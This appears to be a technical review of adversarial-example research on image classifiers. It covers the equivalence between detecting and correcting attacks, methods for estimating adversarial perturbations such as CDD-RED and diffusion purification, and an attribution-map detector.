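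The converse also holds. A system can use a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and reject any input z if the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of z. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by up to ε to produce z. The classifier labels the midpoint between x and z correctly, because it is within ε/2 of x. If the classifier labels z incorrectly, the system rejects z, because the midpoint is also within ε/2 of z and has a different label. The system also rejects clean images that lie close to a boundary between labels, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. That accuracy is guaranteed only to be at least the classifier's robust accuracy.

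Coding theory has the same rule. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by replacing the garbled message with the nearest valid one.

The construction restores the label but not the true δ. The accepted image a can be up to ε away from x, while the attacked image was at most ε/2 away, so a may be a worse estimate of the clean image than the input itself. For example, two photographs of the same dog, taken a moment apart, could both be within ε/2 of z. The classifier would be right whichever one the attacker started from, because they have the same label, but there would be no way to tell from z which one it was. By the theorem, then, detection is about as hard as correct labelling, while recovering the perturbation is harder.

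### How much the slow search matters

The search in step 2 is far too slow to use. It has to cover every image in a region with one dimension per pixel value, and neural networks have no simple structure that the search could exploit. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) describes a similar method that is practical. Before classifying an input, the method moves it step by step towards an image with higher likelihood under a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise. An ℓ∞ limit on the total movement keeps the image from drifting into another class. The theorem doesn't cover this search because it is guided by likelihood instead of a detector's output.

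Tramèr argued that a detector implying a robust classifier would be surprising even if that classifier were impossibly slow, because nobody knew how to make classifiers more robust by spending unlimited computing time. The limit seemed to be data, since training on adversarial images already gave 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set but did much worse on new images. The construction that turns a detector into a classifier uses no training data beyond what the detector had.

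Later theory complicates this reply. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that computation after the input arrives can give robustness that no fixed model of limited size can match. But their proof is for a specially built generative task, where each input has many valid answers. They also note that when Croce and colleagues tested defences of this kind on image classifiers in 2022, they did no better than fixed models under attacks designed for those defences.

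*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of that work, compares detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means answering correctly despite the attack. The two are equivalent for classification, even when attacker and defender both have limited resources, but not for generative tasks. The paper constructs a generative task where detection is harder, since mitigation is possible and detection is provably impossible.

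### Fourteen detectors that promised too much

The theorem gives a quick way to check a published detector, which is to see whether any classifier at ε/2 comes close to the robust accuracy reported for the detector at ε. Tramèr did this for 14 detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the sum from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. This figure is cautious because the sum can count the same image twice. He had to leave out papers that reported only an AUC, because an AUC does not usefully limit the robust risk.

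For 12 of the 14, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Dataset and norm | Detector's budget ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
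| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The third row shows one of the two detectors that passed. Some failures were less glaring than those in the table; one of the 12 implied 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. At the other extreme, one detector's reported result was at least 74% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 4 with a 9.

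Most of the papers tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks and treated success against those as robustness to all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks. The check shows that a detection result, if correct, would also be a breakthrough in classification, though it doesn't prove that the result is wrong. None of the papers had mentioned this implication for classification.

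Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget succeeds, so weak tests can't inflate their figures. Certified classifiers and detectors have about the same robust accuracy when the detector's budget is twice the classifier's. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

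Classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of the comparisons need updating. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. The best robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255, and the newest models dated from 2024. A larger budget can only lower these figures. The two CIFAR-10 detectors in the table with budgets of 20/255 and 26/255 imply robust accuracy of about 80% at 10/255 and 13/255, which is still higher than any classifier on the leaderboard achieves. The 76% implied at 5/255 on ImageNet is also still too high. But the ImageNet detector that implied 68% at 1/255 no longer looks implausible, since the leaderboard's most robust ImageNet model gets 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% at four times that budget.

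There may also be a limit to robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with model size and data, and predicted that it will level off at about 90% on CIFAR-10. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like their original label. If no classifier can exceed 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, then by the theorem no detector can exceed 90% at 16/255.

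Rejection can still be useful in combination with other methods. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the defender see the unlabelled test images before choosing a classifier, and added a rejection rule based on Tramèr's converse construction. The comparable guarantee without rejection requires that a classifier perfectly robust at 2ε exists. Rejection lowers the required robustness to 2ε/3, although the procedure may fail to find a suitable classifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cite. The comparison favours their method, because a rejected attack counts as a success for it, while an ordinary classifier has to label every image.

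### Why both answers are right

In the Gaussian example, the detector has to recognize one kind of perturbation, whose signs are unrelated to the texture, whereas in the theorem it has to handle every perturbation the budget allows.

An attacker who knows about the energy score can easily evade it. Shifting an entry against the sign of its residual lowers the energy by about 28 on average, in the same units as before, while shifting it without regard to the residual raises the energy by 4. If the attacker shifts one-eighth of the entries against their residuals and the rest without regard to them, the two effects cancel and the energy stays at its clean level. The attacker can choose the signs of the remaining seven-eighths to mislead the classifier, so the attack keeps about seven-eighths of its strength against a linear classifier.

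The defender could add a second score to catch this trick, and the attacker could adapt again. Tramèr's theorem implies that if no attack within budget ε could evade a set of scores, those scores could in principle be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. An operator who faces only known attacks, not adapted to the detector, can stop adding scores much earlier, because a detector can work well against those attacks even when its estimate of δ is mostly noise.

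## How can the perturbation be estimated from the attacked image alone?

Many pairs of clean image and perturbation add up to the same adversarial image, so x' alone doesn't determine δ. A recovery model needs other information, such as what photographs look like, what past attacks looked like, or how the classifier responds. Gong and colleagues used all three by training a denoiser on pairs of adversarial and clean images and using a classifier to correct it.

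### Why matching pixels isn't enough

Gong and colleagues started with a plain denoiser, a network D trained to minimise ‖D(x') − x‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between its output for the attacked image x' and the clean image x, averaged over the training pairs. Liao and colleagues had earlier built a denoiser for a 2017 competition on defending classifiers, but theirs predicted the noise directly.

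The plain denoiser restored the clean label only 42.8% of the time, even though its outputs were closer to the clean images than those of either comparison method, with an average ℓ2 distance of 9.32.

An error of that length can be harmless or disastrous depending on its direction, which ℓ2 distance doesn't measure. Suppose a linear classifier has weights with an ℓ2 length of 1, and its input is a photograph with 150,528 pixel values. An error of length 9.32 in a random direction typically moves the classifier's score by about 0.024, while an error of the same length along the weights moves it by 9.32, or 388 times as much.

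A plain denoiser is also likely to leave harmful errors. Where it is unclear which way the attacker moved a pixel, a small correction is safest, so the denoiser's output still contains a weakened copy of the attack. If the attack was much stronger than necessary, the weakened copy still works.

### Adding a classifier to the training

Gong and colleagues' own method is class-discriminative denoising, or CDD-RED. To train it, they ran PGD, FGSM and C&W against five ImageNet classifiers and kept 3,000 successful attacks for each of the 15 combinations. They used 37,500 of the resulting 45,000 adversarial images for training and the rest for validation. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 1/255 to just under 40/255 for PGD, and from 1/255 to just under 20/255 for FGSM. The denoiser is DnCNN, a standard convolutional network for removing noise, and the classifier that guides it is VGG19.

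For each training pair, the method works as follows:

1. Apply the same random transformation to x and x'.
2. Run the transformed x' through the denoiser and measure how far the output is from the transformed x, pixel by pixel.
3. Give VGG19 the denoiser's output and the transformed x, and measure how much its answers differ.
4. Subtract the denoiser's output from the transformed x' to get the perturbation estimate. Add this estimate to the transformed x, and measure how much VGG19's answer differs from its answer for the transformed x'.
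5. Adjust the denoiser to reduce a weighted sum of these three measurements.

Leaving out the transformations, the loss for one pair is

‖D(x') − x‖₁ + λ [ CE(f̂(D(x')), f̂(x)) + CE(f̂(x + x' − D(x')), f̂(x')) ],

where f̂ is VGG19 and λ is 0.025. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the classifier gives both images the same probabilities for every label.

The two cross-entropy terms measure how the same estimation error affects the classifier at two different images. Let e be the part of δ that the estimate misses. Then D(x') equals x + e, and the clean image plus the estimated perturbation equals x' − e. The first term penalises e if adding it to the clean image changes the classifier's prediction, and the second penalises e if subtracting it from the adversarial image does. For a linear classifier, e would shift the score by the same amount in both cases. A neural network can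 be sensitive to e near one image but not near the other, so the second term adds information.

The transformations make the training images more varied. Gong and colleagues considered only spatial ones, because operations such as blurring would damage the perturbation that the denoiser must learn. They tried rotation, translation, cutting out a patch, cropping with padding, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Only cropping with padding and CutMix improved both pixel error and prediction alignment, and combining them worked even better.

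The cross-entropy terms use a transformed pair only if VGG19 still gives each image the label it had before the transformation. A crop might remove the dog from a photograph of a dog, or remove enough of the perturbation that the attack no longer works. In the second case, step 4 would train the denoiser to produce estimates that don't fool the classifier. When Gong and colleagues kept every transformation, alignment with the adversarial labels fell by 4.5 points and the pixel error rose from 13.04 to 15.52.

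Training is slow. One pass through the data took about 35 minutes on a single graphics card, so the maximum of 300 passes would take about a week. The plain denoiser took 14 minutes per pass. Once trained, the two are about equally fast because they use the same network.

### How close the estimates come

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 28,000 new adversarial images from the same attacks and classifiers. They compared it with the plain denoiser and with denoised smoothing, a 2020 defence that puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Denoised smoothing's training loss includes pixel error and alignment on the clean side, but no term for the adversarial side.

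| | Plain denoiser | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (ℓ2) | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Alignment with clean labels | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
| Alignment with adversarial labels | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |

CDD-RED restores the clean label about as often as denoised smoothing, but its pixel error is about a third smaller and its estimates reproduce the attack's wrong label 8 percentage points more often. It is therefore preferable for studying the perturbation, but offers little advantage to an operator who only wants correct labels.

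The plain denoiser's results suggest that it removes too little of the perturbation. In the four-pixel example, an estimate of half the true size could satisfy alignment on only one side, which is the adversarial side if the attack is so strong that half of it still fools the classifier. This would explain why the denoiser did so much better on that side.

Even CDD-RED's estimates are far from exact. In a separate test on PGD images, the adversarial images were on average 20.60 from the clean ones, and CDD-RED's outputs were 11.73 away. The error in the estimated perturbation was therefore more than half as large as the perturbation itself. *SHERLOC* (2026), which presents a method for learning the structure of an attacker's perturbations, cites Gong and colleagues as showing that the "exact perturbations" are recoverable, but these figures don't support that.

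Gong and colleagues also added between 0% and 100% of each perturbation to the clean image to test whether the estimates shrank with it. Denoised smoothing greatly overestimated the perturbation. CDD-RED followed the true size most closely overall, but the plain denoiser was closer when less than 40% of the perturbation was present.

The next table shows how the results depend on λ, the weight of the two cross-entropy terms.

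| Weight λ | Pixel error | Alignment with clean labels | Alignment with adversarial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.92 | 47.61% | 73.37% |
| 0.0125 | 12.79 | 81.00% | 78.25% |
| 0.025 | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| 0.05 | 14.85 | 85.56% | 79.94% |

With a weight of 0, the method is the plain denoiser plus the transformations. The transformations raise alignment with clean labels by about 5 points, from 42.80% to 47.61%, and the cross-entropy terms add another 38 points. The first small increase in the weight brings most of the gain and most of the rise in pixel error. Doubling the weight from 0.025 to 0.05 makes all three measures slightly worse.

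The guiding classifier also matters. ResNet50 worked about as well as VGG19, but with a version of ResNet50 trained to resist attacks, alignment with clean labels fell to 57.88%. Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to the robust classifier's lower accuracy. Another likely reason is that a leftover perturbation barely changes a robust classifier's output, so the cross-entropy terms do little to train the denoiser to remove it.

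An operator can't compute any of these three measures for a real input, because they all require the clean image or its label. For adversarial alignment, substituting the recovered image D(x') for the true x would make the test meaningless. Adding the estimated perturbation x' − D(x') to D(x') gives x' again, so the labels would always match. The 80.43% measures how the model performed on test pairs, so an investigator can't use it to judge whether a particular estimate is good.

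### Recovery models trained for other purposes

In concurrent work, Souri and colleagues also used a classifier to guide the recovery model. Their loss measures how the recovered image differs from the clean one in its pixels, in the activations of an inner layer of VGG16, and in its label. It also includes a term for recognising the attack. They left out shortcuts between the network's input and output so that the perturbation couldn't pass straight through.

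The estimates kept more useful detail for some attacks than for others. On Tiny ImageNet, the recogniser identified PGD images 99.9% of the time with the estimated perturbation, about the same as with the true one. For the ℓ2 version of C&W, whose perturbations are much smaller, it was right 66.3% of the time with the estimate and 96.4% with the true perturbation.

Yao and colleagues trained their network to output the perturbation itself, which doesn't change the pixel loss. They started with a trained DnCNN, tuned it on denoising alone, and then trained it together with the network that infers traits of the attacker's model.

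All of these recovery models need examples of attacks. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* tests two methods that don't, JPEG reconstruction and compressed sensing, which rebuilds an image from a limited number of measurements. Subtracting the rebuilt image from the adversarial one can leave a clearly visible mark, but the result also contains any ordinary detail that the reconstruction loses.

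### Attacking the image a second time

If an attack can move an image across a boundary between labels, a second attack can move it back. The defender could then reverse the second perturbation to estimate the first.

Gong and colleagues used PGD to estimate the perturbation. They assumed the defender knew the true label, the classifier and the attack budget, which is far more than an operator usually knows. The strongest version restored the true label for 99.8% of the images. But its outputs were an average distance of 27.53 from the clean images, further than the adversarial images, which were 20.60 away. Adding the estimated perturbation to the clean image reproduced the wrong label only 4.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% when CDD-RED estimated the perturbation.

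The second attack adds a new perturbation that pushes the prediction toward the true label but leaves much of the old one in place. A denoiser trained only to restore labels could learn to do something similar, which may explain why denoised smoothing produced accurate labels but a large pixel error. CDD-RED's adversarial term discourages this by requiring whatever the denoiser removes to work as an attack when added to the clean image.

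The defender can estimate the perturbation without knowing the true label. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attacked each adversarial image a second time, pushing it away from its wrong label and stopping as soon as the label changed. The idea is that an efficient attack moves an image only just past the decision boundary, so the first new label is probably the original one. The table shows their results on ImageNet with DeepFool as the second attack. The cosine similarity compares the original perturbation with the reverse of the second one.

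| Original attack | Length of original perturbation (ℓ2) | Length of second perturbation (ℓ2) | Cosine similarity | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.184 | 0.0044 | 0.319 | 92.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.145 | 0.0004 | 0.780 | 99.7% |
| C&W | 0.154 | 0.0046 | 0.842 | 99.3% |
| LocalSearch | 6.369 | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 98.7% |

LocalSearch changes a few pixels at a time and uses no gradients. The second attack restored nearly all the labels even though its perturbation had almost nothing in common with the first. For C&W, the second perturbation was only 3% as long as the first, so subtracting it would leave nearly all of δ in the image.

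The direction of the second perturbation can still be informative. For C&W on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the two perturbations was 0.978, because both attacks look for the shortest path across the same boundary. If the defender also knew the length of δ, rescaling the second perturbation to that length would give an estimate that differs from δ by about a fifth of δ's length. The second attack doesn't reveal that length, but it isn't needed to compare perturbations by cosine similarity, as Gong and colleagues did to identify an attack.

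The method depends on the original label being just across the boundary. Morimoto and colleagues also tested targeted attacks aimed at the classifier's fifth most likely label. When these attacks used FGSM on ImageNet, the second attack restored only about 15% of the original labels. The perturbations were about 20 times as long as those of untargeted FGSM, and other labels may have lain between the attacked image and its original label.

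### Splitting the image into two parts

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, asked when the clean image and the perturbation can be separated with a mathematical guarantee. They used two dictionaries. One contains training images, grouped by class, and the other contains perturbations made by attacking those images, grouped by class and by the norm that limited the attack. An adversarial image should then be a mixture of training images from one class plus a mixture of perturbations from one group:

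x' = S·a + P·b,

where the columns of S are the training images, the columns of P are the perturbations, and a and b contain the weights of the mixtures. Many choices of a and b fit this equation. The method chooses the one with the smallest total when it adds up the ℓ2 lengths of the weights in each group, which favours solutions that use few groups.

The guarantee holds under three conditions:

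- The clean image is exactly a mixture of training images from its own class, and δ is exactly a mixture of perturbations from the matching group.
- No image other than zero is both a mixture of those training images and a mixture of those perturbations.
- The columns in the two correct groups cover the possible mixtures closely, and the columns in all the other groups are far enough away in angle.

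The theorem then guarantees the correct class and the correct type of attack. Recovery of δ itself isn't part of the theorem, but it follows if the solution uses only the two correct groups, because under the second condition the only way to split x' between them is into x and δ.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. It's reasonable for photographs of one face under different lighting, which are close to being mixtures of a few basic images, but not for photographs of dogs in general. For the perturbations, Thaker and colleagues argue that because a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, the gradient at a new image is a mixture of the gradients at training images in the same region, if there are any. This argument fits ℓ2 attacks best, because their perturbation is a multiple of the gradient. An ℓ∞ attack such as FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, and the signs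 of a mixed gradient generally can't be obtained by mixing the signs of the training gradients.

They tested the method on photographs of 38 people, using PGD attacks limited in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). The undefended network was right about 24% of the time. The dictionary method identified the right person 96% of the time, and the original network was right 91% of the time when given the reconstructed face. Without the dictionary of perturbations, which models the attack, the network was right on only 2% of reconstructed faces.

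On face images, Thaker and colleagues' method identified the correct attack type only 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It therefore often reconstructed a recognisable face but attributed the rest of the image to the wrong kind of perturbation. On MNIST digits, it identified 83% of the labels and 52% of the attack types correctly. The method solves an approximate version of the problem that doesn't require an exact fit, so even a correct answer gives only an estimate of the perturbation δ.

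### Diffusion models

Much of the recent work replaces the denoiser with a diffusion model. *NADD* (2026) traces this approach back to denoised smoothing. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds Gaussian noise to the input to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove all the noise step by step. The difference between input and output can serve as an estimate of the perturbation. The model doesn't need to be trained on attacks.

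What a diffusion purifier removes from an attacked image is a poor estimate of the perturbation δ. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that PGD moved CIFAR-10 images about 1.1 away from the clean images in ℓ2 distance. After purification, the images were 2.8 to 3.6 away, depending on the sampling method. Estimating δ as zero everywhere would therefore have been more accurate than using what the purifier removed.

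Most of the added distance comes from the purifier's own random noise. Liu and Wei found that this noise affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. When they used the same random numbers every time, the purifier shrank a cloud of slightly different versions of an image from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. The purifier therefore removes much of the difference between x and x', but it maps both to images other than x. Without the clean image, an investigator can't tell which part of the change was δ.

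In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead trained a diffusion model on attacked images. While a standard diffusion model learns to predict the Gaussian noise in an image, theirs learns to predict that noise plus a scaled share of the adversarial perturbation, so that removing both leads back to the clean image. They used PGD to make training perturbations that would still fool the classifier after purification, then fine-tuned an existing diffusion model for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of its original training.

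They proved that the average squared distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most a constant times the training loss. If the loss were zero, the model would recover x exactly, and therefore δ. The loss can't reach zero in practice, because the Gaussian noise destroys some detail and several clean images could have led to the same noisy one. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an attacker who knew the defence, classification accuracy was 47.7% with their method and 42.2% with DiffPure. Accuracy measures correct labels, so the gain is only indirect evidence of a better perturbation estimate.

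*DBLP* (2025) also trains a model to go from noisy adversarial images to clean ones, but uses fewer steps to save time and preserve fine detail. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) found that perturbations damage an image's high frequencies, which carry fine detail, more than its low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading. Its method therefore copies low-frequency content from the adversarial image back into the purified one at each step. This should keep much of the ordinary image out of the perturbation estimate, but the estimate will also miss most of any low-frequency change the attacker made.

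## How can a recovery model be used to flag adversarial images? The example of attribution maps

In an appendix to their paper, Gong and colleagues described the detector mentioned earlier. It compares attribution maps, which show the regions that support a label, from before and after recovery.

The detector handles an input z in five steps:

1. Classify z to get its label, f(z).
2. Compute the attribution map of z for that label.
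3. Run the recovery model on z to get D(z).
4. Classify D(z) and compute its attribution map for its own label, f(D(z)), which may differ from f(z).
5. Measure how much the two maps differ, and flag z if the difference passes a threshold.

None of these steps uses the clean image, so the operator can run the detector on real inputs. The detector needs no training beyond the recovery model's, although someone has to choose the threshold.

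### How Grad-CAM makes the maps

Gong and colleagues made their maps with Grad-CAM, a method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016) to explain the decisions of convolutional networks. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of such a network responds to some visual pattern and produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing where in the image that pattern appears. In VGG19, for example, this layer has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The rest of the network turns these maps into one score per label.

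To make a map for a label c, Grad-CAM does the following:

1. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient of c's score, which is how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map. This gives one weight per filter, which is positive if the filter's pattern counts towards c and negative if it counts against c.
3. In each cell, multiply every filter's number by its weight, add up the results, and replace any negative total with zero.

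If Aₖ(i) is the number for filter k in cell i, and wₖ is that filter's weight for label c, the map is

M(i) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(i)).

The result is a coarse heat map with high values where the image supports label c. A shorter paper, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), combines the map with gradients for individual pixels to get a sharper picture. Detection doesn't require this detail, because it depends only on whether the classifier's evidence has moved to another part of the image.

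### Why removing a perturbation moves the map

In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the clean image shows a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, and the attacker's label is "shower curtain". A toy classifier shows how a small change could move the attribution map in such a case. It has one filter that responds to feathers and another that responds to folds of cloth, and the image has only two regions, the bird and the background.

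| Filter | Bird | Background, clean | Background, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Folds | 1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The score for "ptarmigan" is twice the total for feathers minus the total for folds. The score for "shower curtain" is twice the total for folds minus the total for feathers. On the clean image, "ptarmigan" scores 4.2 and "shower curtain" scores 3.6. The map for "ptarmigan" has a value of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 on the bird. On the background the sum is negative, so the map is set to 0 there.

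The attacker raises the folds filter's response to the background from 2.8 to 3.2, and "shower curtain" now has the higher score, 4.4 to 3.8. The map for this label is 0 on the bird and 2 × 3.2 − 1 = 5.4 on the background. All the heat has moved from the bird to the background, although only one response rose, by a seventh.

A recovery model that removes three-quarters of this increase brings the response down to 2.9. "Ptarmigan" again has the highest score, 4.1 to 3.8, and the attribution map again highlights the bird. The two maps have nothing in common, so the detector flags the input.

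The heat moved in this example only because the label changed. The map for "ptarmigan" is 5 on the bird and 0 on the background both before and after the attack. In a real network, a perturbation can also move the map for a fixed label, because it changes many of the filters' responses. In VGG19, the perturbation can change the weights too, since several layers follow the last convolutional layer and the gradients depend on the image. ResNet50 averages each feature map and applies one linear layer, so its weights for a given label are the same for every image.

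Gong and colleagues argue for comparing attribution maps because a perturbation too small to notice in the pixels can clearly change the maps for both the true label and the attacker's label. A good recovery model should undo this change.

### An example with 16 cells

A common way to compare two maps is to keep only the highest-valued cells of each and compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets, which is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one. An IoU of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no cells.

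For example, each map might have 16 cells in four rows of four, numbered from left to right and top to bottom. The operator keeps the four hottest cells of each map and flags an input if the IoU is below 0.3.

| | Adversarial image | Clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Label before recovery | bookcase | dog |
| Hottest cells before recovery | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 13, 14 |
| Label after recovery | dog | dog |
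| Hottest cells after recovery | 9, 10, 13, 14 | 9, 10, 11, 13 |
| Cells in both sets | 0 | 3 |
| Cells in at least one set | 8 | 5 |
| IoU | 0 | 0.6 |
| Flagged? | Yes | No |

The adversarial image shows a dog in the lower left corner, but the perturbation makes the classifier predict "bookcase" because of something in the upper right. After recovery, the four hottest cells of the attribution map are back on the dog and don't overlap with the four from before, so the IoU is 0. The clean image also shows a dog. The recovery model removes a little texture from this image, which replaces one of the four hottest cells with a neighbouring one, but the IoU is 0.6, well above the threshold.

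With four cells in each set, the IoU can only be 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.6 or 1, so this detector flags an input when the sets share at most one cell. If the maps were unrelated and their cells were drawn at random, the sets would still share at least two cells 24% of the time, and the detector would miss the attack in those cases. Real maps probably overlap more often than this, since the main object in a photograph tends to be near the middle.

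The adversarial label also matters. If a perturbation changes "Siberian husky" to "Alaskan malamute", both labels depend on evidence from the same dog, and the attribution maps may be nearly identical before and after recovery. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack often ends at a similar label because it is the easiest to reach.

### Which measure did the detector use?

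The IoU in this example is an assumption. Gong and colleagues wrote that an adversarial image will show high "attribution dissimilarity" before and after recovery, but their appendix doesn't define the measure. They used IoU to compare maps elsewhere in the paper, so it is a reasonable guess. Anyone reproducing the detector can check the code they released with the paper.

The choice can change the result. Suppose the heat in six cells is (10, 10, 2, 2, 0, 0) before recovery and (0, 0, 2, 2, 10, 10) after it. The two sets of four hottest cells share only the two cells with a heat of 2, so the IoU is 0.33 and the input passes. The cosine similarity is only 0.04 because nearly all the heat has moved, so a detector using cosine similarity would almost certainly flag the input. IoU also depends on how many cells count as hot, which the appendix doesn't specify either.

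### What the experiment found

Gong and colleagues called their detection results "preliminary". They presented one figure of these results, which shows the detector's ROC curves with two recovery models, CDD-RED and denoised smoothing. The area under the curve was larger with CDD-RED. They didn't state either area in the text, or the true positive rate at any particular false positive rate.

They tested the detector on the test images from their main experiments, so the results cover only attacks and classifiers represented in the recovery model's training data. The figure has no curve for the plain denoiser or for a detector designed by anyone else. Their review of earlier work mentions a detector that tracks how sensitive attributions are to changes in the input, which would have been a natural comparison. The experiment is therefore evidence that CDD-RED suits this detector better than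 denoised smoothing does, but it doesn't show how the detector compares with others.

*Reverse Engineer of Deceptions* (Yao, 2025), a doctoral dissertation by one of the original paper's two lead authors, returns to this work. Its chapter on recovery repeats the claim that a recovery model's output can guide the design of a detector. The chapter also repeats the original results for pixel error and prediction alignment, but it includes no detection experiment.

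In the main paper, Gong and colleagues also compared the attribution map of each estimated image with the map of the true image it stands for, using both the true label and the attacker's label. This gave four IoU scores for each pair of images, and CDD-RED had more high scores than the other two recovery models. In the ptarmigan example, CDD-RED's map for the true label was also the closest to the clean image's map.

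Each of these four scores compares an estimate with the truth for a fixed label, and a high score is good. The detector instead compares the maps of an input and its recovered version, whose labels may differ, and it can flag an adversarial image only if their IoU is low. Accurate maps may not help much with this. If a recovery model restores the "dog" label but gets its map wrong, the wrong map will probably still differ from the "bookcase" map, and the detector will still flag the image. Accuracy should matter more on clean images, where any error in the recovered map makes a false alarm more likely. But Gong and colleagues computed the scores only from adversarial images and their estimates, so the scores don't show how much the recovery model changes the maps of clean images.

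### Would it be enough to check whether the label changes?

The detector classifies both z and D(z) before it compares any maps. The operator could stop there and flag z whenever the two labels differ. This label-change test takes less computation because it doesn't use gradients. It also works with a classifier that the operator can only query, whereas Grad-CAM requires access to the network's inner layers.

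Gong and colleagues didn't report how well this test works, but their prediction alignment figures give a minimum for its true positive rate. A successful attack gives x' a different label from x. If recovery restores the clean label, it has changed the label of x', so the test flags the image. The true positive rate on successful attacks is therefore at least as high as the alignment with clean labels, which is about 86% for CDD-RED, 87% for denoised smoothing and 43% for the plain denoiser.

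The actual rates may be higher, because recovery can also give an image a third label, neither the clean one nor the attacker's. Alignment counts this as a failure, but the label-change test flags the image anyway. It misses only the images that keep the attacker's label. If a is the share of images that return to the clean label and t is the share that get a third one,

TPR = a + t,

and Gong and colleagues reported only a.

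The bound assumes that every attack in the test succeeded. Gong and colleagues stated this for their training and validation images but not for the test images. A few failures would make little difference. If 5% of the test attacks had failed and all of those images had kept their clean label after recovery, the bound for CDD-RED would fall from 85.7% to 85.0% of the successful attacks.

The minimum also depends on the attack. In a separate test, Gong and colleagues ran PGD against ResNet50 with two step sizes, with and without a random starting point. Alignment with clean labels was 93–95% for CDD-RED, 91–94% for denoised smoothing and 40–61% for the plain denoiser. A label-change test with CDD-RED would therefore catch at least 93% of the successful attacks in this test without using attribution maps.

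A large area under the ROC curve is therefore what one would expect even if the maps added nothing. The label-change test gives a yes-or-no answer, so it has one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Joining that point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an area of

(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

With a true positive rate of 86% and an assumed false positive rate of 5%, the area under the ROC curve is about 0.90. Attribution maps for different labels usually differ, so the map detector might succeed mostly because the labels changed.

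### Where could CDD-RED's advantage come from?

CDD-RED and denoised smoothing restore the clean label about equally often, so label recovery can't explain why CDD-RED did better in the detection experiment. Gong and colleagues found that the classifier's raw scores for the recovered images were also about equally far from its scores for the clean images, with an average distance of 37.07 for CDD-RED and 37.21 for denoised smoothing. If the two models also produce third labels about equally often, CDD-RED's advantage must come from clean images or from the maps. This is an inference from the published figures, and nobody has tested it directly.

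The assumption about third labels could be wrong. Third labels could raise the true positive rate by as much as 14.3 percentage points for CDD-RED and 13.4 for denoised smoothing. Denoised smoothing has the larger pixel error, so it may well give more images a third label, and it would then have the higher true positive rate on the label-change test. In that case, CDD-RED would need a bigger advantage elsewhere to be the better detector.

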